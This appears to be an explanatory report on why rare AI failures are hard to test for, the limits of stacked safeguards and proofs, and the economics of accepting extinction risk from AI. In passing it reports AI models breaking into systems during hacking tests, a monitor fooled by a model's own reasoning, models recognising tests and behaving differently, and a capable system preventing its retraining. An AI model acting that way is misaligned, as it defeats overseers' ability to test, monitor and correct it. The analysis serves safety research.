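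They tested the method on several Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and generated 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than the worst ones. The method also did well at predicting when a model would choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question, but such answers may not reflect what a model would do as an agent.

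For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the chance of one specific harmful answer. This takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled up to 500 answers per query and looked for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

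This improves on the rule of three because it lets a developer forecast failures from a test that had none. However, the researchers never extended a forecast by more than a factor of about 1,000, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means a factor of a million. They think the trend would continue, but checking it would require the enormous test that the method is meant to avoid. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and that nobody adapts an attack after seeing it fail. The method could completely miss a failure with a rare trigger, because every query without the trigger might score close to zero.

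### Stacking safeguards

Suppose a developer puts three safeguards around a model, and each misses 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same action only once in a billion. Testers could check each safeguard with 3,000 trials, so 9,000 trials would seem to replace the three billion needed to test the combined failure rate directly.

Suppose instead that 1% of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness that all three share. The chance that all of them fail is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than if they failed independently. The 9,000 trials would not reveal this difference, because they test each safeguard separately.

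Butler and Finelli examined the same idea in aviation, where engineers hoped to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the combined system's failure rate is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

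Experiments contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In one, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such versions of one program on a million inputs each. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen without copying, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input once in a million inputs, but in this example they do so once in 10,000.

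Testing for a shared weakness runs into the original problem, because joint failures can be too rare to observe. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof that the versions fail independently could overestimate the system's safety by a factor of hundreds.

AI safeguards can fail together in many ways. Developers often build a monitor from a model much like the one it watches, and an attacker can search for a request that gets past every layer. Anthropic tested a monitor that missed Mythos 5's break-in because the monitor relied on the model's own mistaken reasoning. Layers still help, and in most experiments several versions together beat a single one, but a developer can't calculate how much they help by multiplying their failure rates.

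Multiplying is easier to defend in one case. Littlewood and Strigini suggest considering the chance that a program has no faults at all, which makes sense only for very simple programs. Suppose a complex safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, and a very simple backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. Then the chance that both fail on a given attempt is at most 1 in 10 million. Hard inputs don't invalidate this calculation, because a faultless backup handles those too. A large AI model is certainly too complex to be this kind of backup, but a switch that physically cuts a network connection might be simple enough.

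### What a proof leaves out

A mathematical proof could replace billions of tests by covering every possible input. Engineers use such proofs to show, for example, that the parts of a program will never get stuck waiting for each other.

Littlewood and Strigini describe two weaknesses of relying on proof. The proof may contain a mistake, in which case the true failure rate could be anything, though they expected better tools to reduce this problem greatly. The deeper weakness is that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. For example, even a correct proof that the design for Anthropic's hacking tests gave Claude no route to the internet would not have stopped Claude from reaching real companies, because the test environment people set up had a configuration error.

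With AI, it is also hard to specify what to prove. "This program never divides by zero" is easy to state mathematically, but nobody has a formal definition of "this model never helps anyone commit fraud". Proofs are therefore more promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that decides which files it may open. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, so engineers couldn't say how much confidence a proof deserved.

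### Why AI is harder to test than older software

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even an ordinary operating system's reliability varies a lot from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. A general-purpose model is used in a far wider range of settings, including some that nobody had thought of when the developer tested it. Users also change their behaviour in response to the model. Once somebody posts a trick for getting round its safeguards, thousands of people can try it the same day, and a failure that testers had correctly measured as one in a million becomes common.

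A flight computer behaves the same way inside and outside a laboratory, but an AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of three million clean tests, only 300,000 then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and they support a limit on the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million. If it recognises every test, none of them show this, but the results look the same. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognise those too.

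Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The newer Claude models that misbehaved in Anthropic's simulated hacking test had recognised the simulation, so they might have been more careful with a real target. Nobody can assume that such errors cancel out, or even tell whether a given test overstates or understates the failure rate.

Finally, AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new or repaired model needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to trust the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure. Retraining a model to remove one unwanted behaviour may also change unrelated behaviours.

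A good record with earlier models is some evidence that the next one will meet the same standard, but less than people might hope. If all n of a company's previous products met a standard, and the company has no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good models in a row, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This estimate is probably optimistic for AI, because the formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, whereas developers release a new model because it can do more.

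### When the calculation itself may be wrong

If testing can't establish a tiny probability, someone may try to calculate it. But the calculation may be wrong, as it was for the Castle Bravo bomb test, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is

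P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a careful assessment puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possible flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about 1,000 times higher than the assessment's figure. Because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, refining the estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

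A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument has a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Arguments about AI safety may well be less reliable than that. For example, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research in early 2026 but rejected the argument for it. With a 1 in 10 chance of a flaw, the total in the example would be about 1 in 10,000.

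Physicists have already had this problem with particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety argument for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk below 2 in a billion a year. It relied partly on cosmic rays having caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. If such collisions destroyed planets, anyone left to study the question would be on a planet that had been lucky, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, but the experts had missed a flaw in a crucial safety argument.

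Some estimates are smaller still. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Even if the physics had only a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, and disaster had a one in a trillion chance of following in that case, the chance of both would be 10⁻²⁴, ten thousand trillion times the physicist's figure.

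One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. But nobody has described how it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. A developer of superintelligence can't use that reply, because people have described several ways superintelligence could go wrong.

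A second argument can reduce the risk of error if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. In the example above, two independent arguments of equal quality would both be flawed only once in a million cases, which would bring the total back down to about two in a billion. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in this way, each covering the possibility that the one before it was wrong. As with safeguards, this works only to the extent that the arguments are independent. Two assessments of an AI model that both rely on the model's written reasoning could be wrong for the same reason.

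### Limits that someone can check

A regulator can set a limit of one failure in a billion, but a developer can't show before release that a general-purpose model meets it. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the approach used in aviation, which was to require a very low failure rate and then certify the software on other evidence, mainly good engineering practice. This approach may still make aircraft safer, but it doesn't show that the software meets the required rate.

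According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s was that assessors should never assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add a separate protection system. An AI regulator could similarly cap how reliable a developer may claim any one safeguard to be. The developer would then have to limit what the model can access, so that a failure the tests missed could not become a catastrophe.

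Regulators could also set limits on failures that happen often enough to measure. Anthropic's search of its hacking tests found about one break-in per 47,000 transcripts, and a developer could use a few hundred thousand similar tests to show that a new model had halved that rate. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar approach for other disasters, because a theory that correctly predicts how often small accidents happen deserves more trust when it is applied to large ones. However, estimating the rate of catastrophes from the rate of attempted break-ins still requires a judgement about how many attempts would end in catastrophe.

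When neither tests nor calculations can support the limit people want, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest choices. People can reject the system, or they can openly accept a weaker limit as a political decision about risk. With driverless cars, people could start with a weaker limit and tighten it as the cars covered more miles. Waiting for evidence works much less well when a failure would be irrecoverable. If the world ran a dangerous AI system for ten years without such a failure, we could rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above 26% a year.

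## How should benefits be weighed against a chance of disaster?

Economists and philosophers have calculated how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI, and their answers range from less than 1% to more than 90%. Their arithmetic is nearly the same, but they disagree about how much extra wealth is worth, whether AI would also lengthen lives, whose lives count, and whether the risk would fall if people waited. Even a favourable calculation would not settle who may take that risk on everyone's behalf.

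### The break-even risk

Suppose people can adopt a technology that has a one-off probability d of destroying everything they value. Let V0 be the value of their future without the technology and V1 its value if the technology works, and count the future after a disaster as zero. The expected value of adopting the technology is (1 − d) × V1, which is greater than V0 only if

d < 1 − V0/V1

For example, a patient might expect to live 10 more years without an operation and 16 if it succeeds. The break-even risk of dying in surgery is then 1 − 10/16, or 37.5%. If the operation would add only one year, the break-even risk falls to 1 − 10/11, or about 9%.

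Only the ratio of V0 to V1 matters, so people whose lives are already good should accept less risk for the same improvement. The rule applies only to a single gamble, because anyone who keeps taking such gambles will eventually lose everything. It also ignores the option of waiting, since it compares adopting the technology now with never adopting it.

### What faster growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) applied this rule in *The A.I. Dilemma* to an AI that raises growth in consumption per person from 2% a year to 10% but might kill everyone as soon as people adopt it. The break-even risk depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, each doubling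 adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume.

Jones sets the scale with a typical American value of life, $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. If we call today's wellbeing 6 and let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, his formulas become 6 + ln c when γ is 1 and 7 − 1/c when γ is 2. The break-even risks for a permanent jump in consumption, with no growth otherwise, are then:

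| Consumption after the jump | Wellbeing if γ = 1 | Break-even risk if γ = 1 | Wellbeing if γ = 2 | Break-even risk if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 6.7 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 100 times | 10.6 | 43% | 6.99 | 14% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100% | 7 | 14% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth can't justify a risk above 14%, because people are already at 6 on a scale that stops at 7. Jones's own limits are lower still, because he assumes the economy would keep growing at 2% a year without AI, so people would eventually get much of the gain anyway.

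He also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make so much difference because extra years of life don't lose value as people get more of them, the way extra dollars do. Jones uses an effective discount rate of 1% a year. At a 1% death rate, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years, and at a 0.5% death rate it is worth about 67. That improvement alone justifies a 25% risk of disaster, and the extra wealth adds only a few percentage points.

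Jones finds the results for γ = 1 unappealing because they imply that infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. If he is right to prefer higher values of γ, wealth alone justifies a risk of only a few per cent, and the case for accepting a larger risk depends on medical advances.

In another version of the model, people can run the AI for as long as they like and then stop. Each year it runs brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. If γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

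If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, whatever the value of γ. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% growth. With a 1% risk, the equivalent loss is only 6%. Doubling a risk that nobody can measure therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none. Jones says he made up both figures.

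The answer also differs for rich and poor people. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times what they consume. For them, a 2% risk is as bad as losing 5% of their consumption, so it is worth taking for 10% growth.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similar conclusion about AI that takes over the world's main decisions, including AI that kills people only later. They found that a planner acting for humanity might refuse to develop such AI if the risk could not be reduced to zero. That result reverses only if wellbeing has no ceiling.

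### What safety is worth

The same value of life can show how much to spend on reducing the risk. At $10 million per life, sparing someone a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of US output per person. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the danger is spread over 20 years. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

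The 5% figure depends on how well the spending works. Spending that removed only half of the risk would be worth half as much. In his full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even if future generations count for nothing. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, reports that the best level of spending is 5.9% of GDP if the measures cut the risk by 20% rather than half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

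The case for spending on safety is stronger than the case for any particular break-even risk, because it depends on fewer contested assumptions. Growiec and Prettner found that their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk even if wellbeing had no ceiling, a case in which the gamble itself might be worth taking. Shulman and Thornley also argue, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already requires governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes. But the spending has to reduce the risk, and nobody knows how much safety an extra billion dollars of research would produce.

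### Waiting to learn

Jones's rule treats the risk as known when people make their choice. If they could learn more first, it may be better to wait, especially when they can't undo the damage.

Suppose a technology will bring $100 billion in benefits if it is harmless, but has a 10% chance of doing $500 billion of permanent damage instead. Adopting it now is worth $40 billion on average. Waiting a year costs $10 billion in benefits but reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can then reject it if necessary. Waiting is therefore worth $81 billion on average. If people could instead adopt it now, notice any harm and stop after losing only $50 billion, adopting it now would be worth $85 billion on average, which is better than waiting.

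In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied this problem for an economy with many industries that learns about a technology's risks over time. They found that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster growth also raises the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful, unlike in Jones's model, where it is purely a benefit.

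Acemoglu and Lensman also found that companies adopt a technology at the wrong pace when other people bear some of the damage. They add in their abstract that applying the same rule to every industry would help but usually wouldn't be enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

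Gradual adoption helps only if a warning comes before a disaster. It would also do little about an accident that began inside an AI company, before any customer had adopted the system.

### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks long delays in building superintelligence would usually be a mistake for people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

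He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would still be 33%.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. The best delay depends on the risk at the start and how quickly safety work reduces it:

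| Risk if launched now | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

These cuts are relative, so a 10% cut over a year lowers a 20% risk to 18%. The chance of a successful launch then rises from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%. In the model, the average person also has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year spent waiting for the launch. The benefit of waiting therefore soon falls below the added risk of dying. If progress is very slow, it is better to launch at once because waiting reduces the risk of disaster so little.

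However, the model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the actual figure is about 0.8% of the world's population, or 170,000 deaths a day. At that rate, waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk fell to about 7%. If the risk started at 20%, the best delay would be several years instead of eight months, even allowing for the population getting older during the delay.

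The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the same assumptions give a break-even risk of about 44%. Bostrom also accepts that few people would flip a coin that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Anyone who refuses that bet values the longer life at less than twice the shorter one, so they shouldn't value 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40 years.

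Bostrom favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the analysis as mostly an argument for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

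### Why the answers differ

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive. Many of them would die during a ten-year delay, so the delay would be a large loss for them. If humanity could last for millions of years, losing ten would hardly matter, while extinction would mean losing them all. Someone who gives future generations much weight should therefore wait even for a small reduction in risk.

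Counting future people can also favour the gamble in Jones's results. With γ at 3 and unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight lowers his break-even risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the break-even risk from 27% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Here Jones is again comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a safer system built 20 years later could provide the same medicine, later generations would lose very little from the delay.

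Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on such reasoning, because if the distant future counts for enough, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

The decision depends just as much on whether waiting reduces the risk. Suppose the break-even risk is 29%, the present risk is 20%, and five years of safety work would cut it to 5%. The gamble passes Jones's test today, but taking it now would add 15 percentage points of extinction risk just to get the benefits five years sooner. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further before applying his calculation. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include economic growth without AI and pauses for safety work, and both weakened the case for accepting a high risk.

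The benefits are uncertain too. Superintelligence might spare humanity and still fail to cure ageing, or its owners might keep the cure for themselves. If such an AI has only some chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with 40, Bostrom's break-even risk falls:

| Chance of 1,400-year lives if people survive | Average years gained by survivors | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
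| 100% | 1,360 | 97% |
| 10% | 136 | 77% |
| 1% | 14 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 3% |

The result depends heavily on counting all of those 1,400 years in full, because even a 1% chance of such long lives would then justify a 25% risk of killing everyone. It would be much harder to justify that risk by the benefits people can already observe, such as faster programming.

Even without superintelligence, people may also live longer than the 40 more years Bostrom assumes, because less dangerous AI tools might find treatments for ageing. Bostrom agrees that if such a breakthrough were in sight, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence, perhaps 50 years, because most would still be alive to benefit.

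### What experts expect and what the public wants

A 10% risk of extinction is at least twice the maximum acceptable risk in Jones's model if AI only increases growth and γ is 2 or 3, but well below the maximum if AI also halves the death rate. Some prominent researchers put the risk at about 10%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave that estimate for the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said 10% was not an unreasonable estimate.

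A larger survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered a much broader range of disasters. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks. They answered anonymously and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasoning. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

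These answers are hard to combine into a single figure. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be above 85%. The experts may have thought that many of the risks would occur together, or used a fairly low threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers helped run the survey, highlighted threats to national security, finance and information technology, so a catastrophe in the survey need not mean extinction.

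The choice of experts also affects the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about safety research may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study it. Panels of risk specialists and of ordinary machine-learning researchers could therefore give very different average risk estimates, and neither would necessarily be right.

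Survey questions are often too vague to measure how much risk the public would tolerate. In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 Australian adults by text message whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and one in four said it does. But someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could reasonably answer yes, and someone who thinks it is 1% might answer no. Asking for a percentage doesn't fully solve the problem. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* warns that such answers may depend heavily on the wording and the options offered.

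Another Australian survey, from 2025, came closer to measuring what people would accept. Of 933 people asked how safe AI should be, 94% expected it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) says that aviation kills about 150 people a year and that experts assess the risk from AI as at least 4,000 times higher. That would be 600,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about a 1 in 13,000 chance each year of killing everyone.

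As in the League of Women Voters survey, respondents did not have to accept any downside to the safety they asked for, such as waiting ten more years for a cancer treatment. Still, a 10% chance of extinction is so much worse than aviation's safety record that most respondents would have to change their minds completely to accept it.

### Whose wellbeing counts?

The break-even rule assigns a value of zero to a future without people. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that some people at AI companies may not see such a future as worthless. He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whatever produces the most wellbeing, no matter who experiences it. If AI systems could be conscious and far happier than people, a total utilitarian might prefer a universe full of them to one with humans.

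This would change the arithmetic. If S is the value of a future in which AI has replaced people, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − d) × V1 + d × S > V0

Suppose V0 is 100 and V1 is 110. If S is zero, the break-even risk is about 9%. If S is 50, it rises to 17%. If S is 100 or more, any risk of human extinction is acceptable.

Hendrycks fears that employees of AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction to keep open the possibility of enormous AI wellbeing, though he doesn't claim that they want people to die out. They might, for instance, release an AI that could take control, even though voters had decided to limit its power. He therefore calls utilitarian influence at these companies an insider threat. He cites a researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior.

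His evidence about what these people would do is weak. The 10% is one person's estimate, and several of his examples are marriages or shared houses that connect Anthropic's staff to effective altruism, a movement influenced by utilitarian ideas. These ties don't show how anyone would choose between human survival and AI wellbeing.

Commenters in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* pointed out that a utilitarian can have good reasons to keep humans alive and in control. AI systems may have no wellbeing, or may suffer. An AI that escaped control would probably pursue some arbitrary goal rather than maximise anyone's happiness, so S could be close to zero or even negative. One commenter also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too.

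People also don't need to be utilitarians to accept a high risk. Bostrom's 97% comes from considering only people alive now, leaving out future generations and conscious machines. Jones's planner is utilitarian, yet accepts a risk of only a few per cent when AI brings wealth without longer lives. Removing utilitarians from AI companies would therefore not guarantee more cautious decisions.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

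When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware. His complaint would be reasonable even if the gamble were a good one. Patients normally decide whether to have an operation, and a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the odds are good. Nobody could opt out of the risk from superintelligence, so in this respect Bostrom's comparison with surgery counts against a company that acts alone.

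Comparing averages can also leave out differences that matter to people. By Bostrom's arithmetic, killing 96% of humanity for certain would be worthwhile if the other 4% then lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would call that mass murder. Jones notes that his model likewise treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would be more cautious about extinction.

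Requiring everyone's consent would go too far in the other direction, because a single objector could then stop a new road or power station, both of which put some unwilling people at risk. A ban on superintelligence would also affect people who never agreed to it. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Someone with a year to live might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse.

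Most people distinguish between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to rescue them from an existing one. A drug company may not test a promising medicine on people who refuse it, even if the results would save more people than the test would kill. On this view, people who would die without superintelligence have a strong claim to medical research, but not to a cure that puts everyone else at risk of death.

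A stricter limit for imposed risks could respect the objection without giving everyone a veto. Starr roughly estimated that people accept 1,000 times less risk when others impose it. Applying that factor to Jones's limit of 4.9% would give about 1 in 20,000. Starr's method has serious weaknesses and he wasn't considering extinction, so the figure shows only how much the limit could change.

People could also decide through their governments. Hendrycks argues that a small group with unusual moral views shouldn't gamble with the future of civilisation, and that objection applies to a company's executives whatever their philosophy. A vote in the United States would give a launch more legitimacy than a company board's decision, but it would still exclude everyone not yet born and the people in other countries, who make up about 95% of those at risk.

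## Should the tolerated failure rate fall as AI grows more capable?

If people use a more capable AI system more widely, and its failures do more harm, its failure rate per use has to fall just to keep the total harm constant. This rule works where people can notice failures and correct them. It fails when a single failure could be irrecoverable, because the risks of successive models then add up. Some people would therefore limit AI to uses where mistakes are reversible, while Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow how fast AI grows more capable so that safety work can keep up.

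### A budget for harm

Suppose people will bear at most B in expected harm a year from an AI system. If they use it N times a year and each failure does harm S, the expected harm is p × N × S, where p is the failure rate per use. The highest tolerable rate is therefore

p = B/(N × S)

If a customer service agent is used a billion times a year and each failure costs $100, a harm budget of $10 million a year allows one failure in 10,000 uses. Suppose a later version is good enough to manage customers' savings, so people use it ten times as often and each failure costs $10,000. The same budget then allows only one failure in 10 million uses. The tolerated rate falls a thousandfold because use has grown tenfold and the loss per failure a hundredfold.

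The calculation applies separately to each kind of failure. The later version may still get a shop's opening hours wrong, which harms a customer no more than before, so the tolerated rate for that mistake falls only tenfold. Severity also depends on what people let the agent do. If it could propose transfers but not make them, its mistakes would do much less harm and the tolerated rate could be higher.

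The tolerated rate falls faster if people think one accident that costs $1 billion is worse than 1,000 accidents that cost $1 million each. Regulators express this view with a steeper limit line on an F–N curve. The equivalent here is to replace S with Sᵃ, where a is greater than 1, to give large accidents extra weight.

| Weight on severity | Fall in the tolerated rate if use grows 10 times and severity 100 times |
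|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1,000 times |
| a = 1.5 | 10,000 times |
| a = 2 | 100,000 times |

Larger benefits are a reason to lower the tolerated rate by less. If ten times the use brings ten times the benefit, people might accept ten times the harm. N then cancels out, and the tolerated rate depends only on severity. The FAA's limits work like this, since they apply per flight hour and don't tighten when airlines fly more. Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risk in proportion to the cube of the benefit. By that estimate, ten times the benefit would justify 1,000 times the harm, which would cancel the whole thousandfold fall in the example.

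That argument relies heavily on Starr's disputed method. Charles Jones's results also suggest that extra wealth is worth less as people get richer, so the budget can't keep growing with the economy.

### Where an average is enough

A budget for expected harm makes sense only if average harm is what matters. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, one bad decision can do unacceptable harm.

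Let ρ (rho) be the most that a single decision can lose, and k the number of decisions a system makes before its developer can retrain it on its mistakes. The most damage it can do in that time is ρk. An agent that can refund up to $100 per decision and makes 100 decisions a minute could lose $10,000 between retrainings if the developer retrained it every minute, but about $100 million if the developer retrained it weekly. So a use can become high-stakes just because people correct errors too slowly.

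Christiano's formal goal is that after T decisions, the system's total loss compared with a well-behaved one should be at most about ρk√T, ignoring a constant factor. If ρ is $100 and k is 100, the limit is $10 million after a million decisions and $100 million after 100 million decisions. At these limits, the average loss per decision falls from $10 to $1 because the system keeps learning from its errors. Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for simpler kinds of learning. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but has no proof.

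His definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Weak systems meet this condition because they can't do either. A much more capable system might prevent its developer from retraining it, and then ρk would no longer limit the damage. Greater capability can therefore make a use high-stakes even if the system's tasks stay the same.

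A low-stakes setting isn't necessarily safe, either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand the steps, because retraining corrects only the errors that people recognise.

### A safety argument that tolerates errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a slightly superhuman research agent is safe even though it sometimes makes errors. The agent works inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and it runs for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human research, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

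The agent may be better at research than the people who check its work, so its developer trains it through debate. One copy of the model breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulated human judge decides who wins. The designers aim for a game in which both copies do best by being honest. The argument for safety then has four steps:

1. Training has brought both copies close to their best strategies.
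2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share below a limit, ε (epsilon).
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

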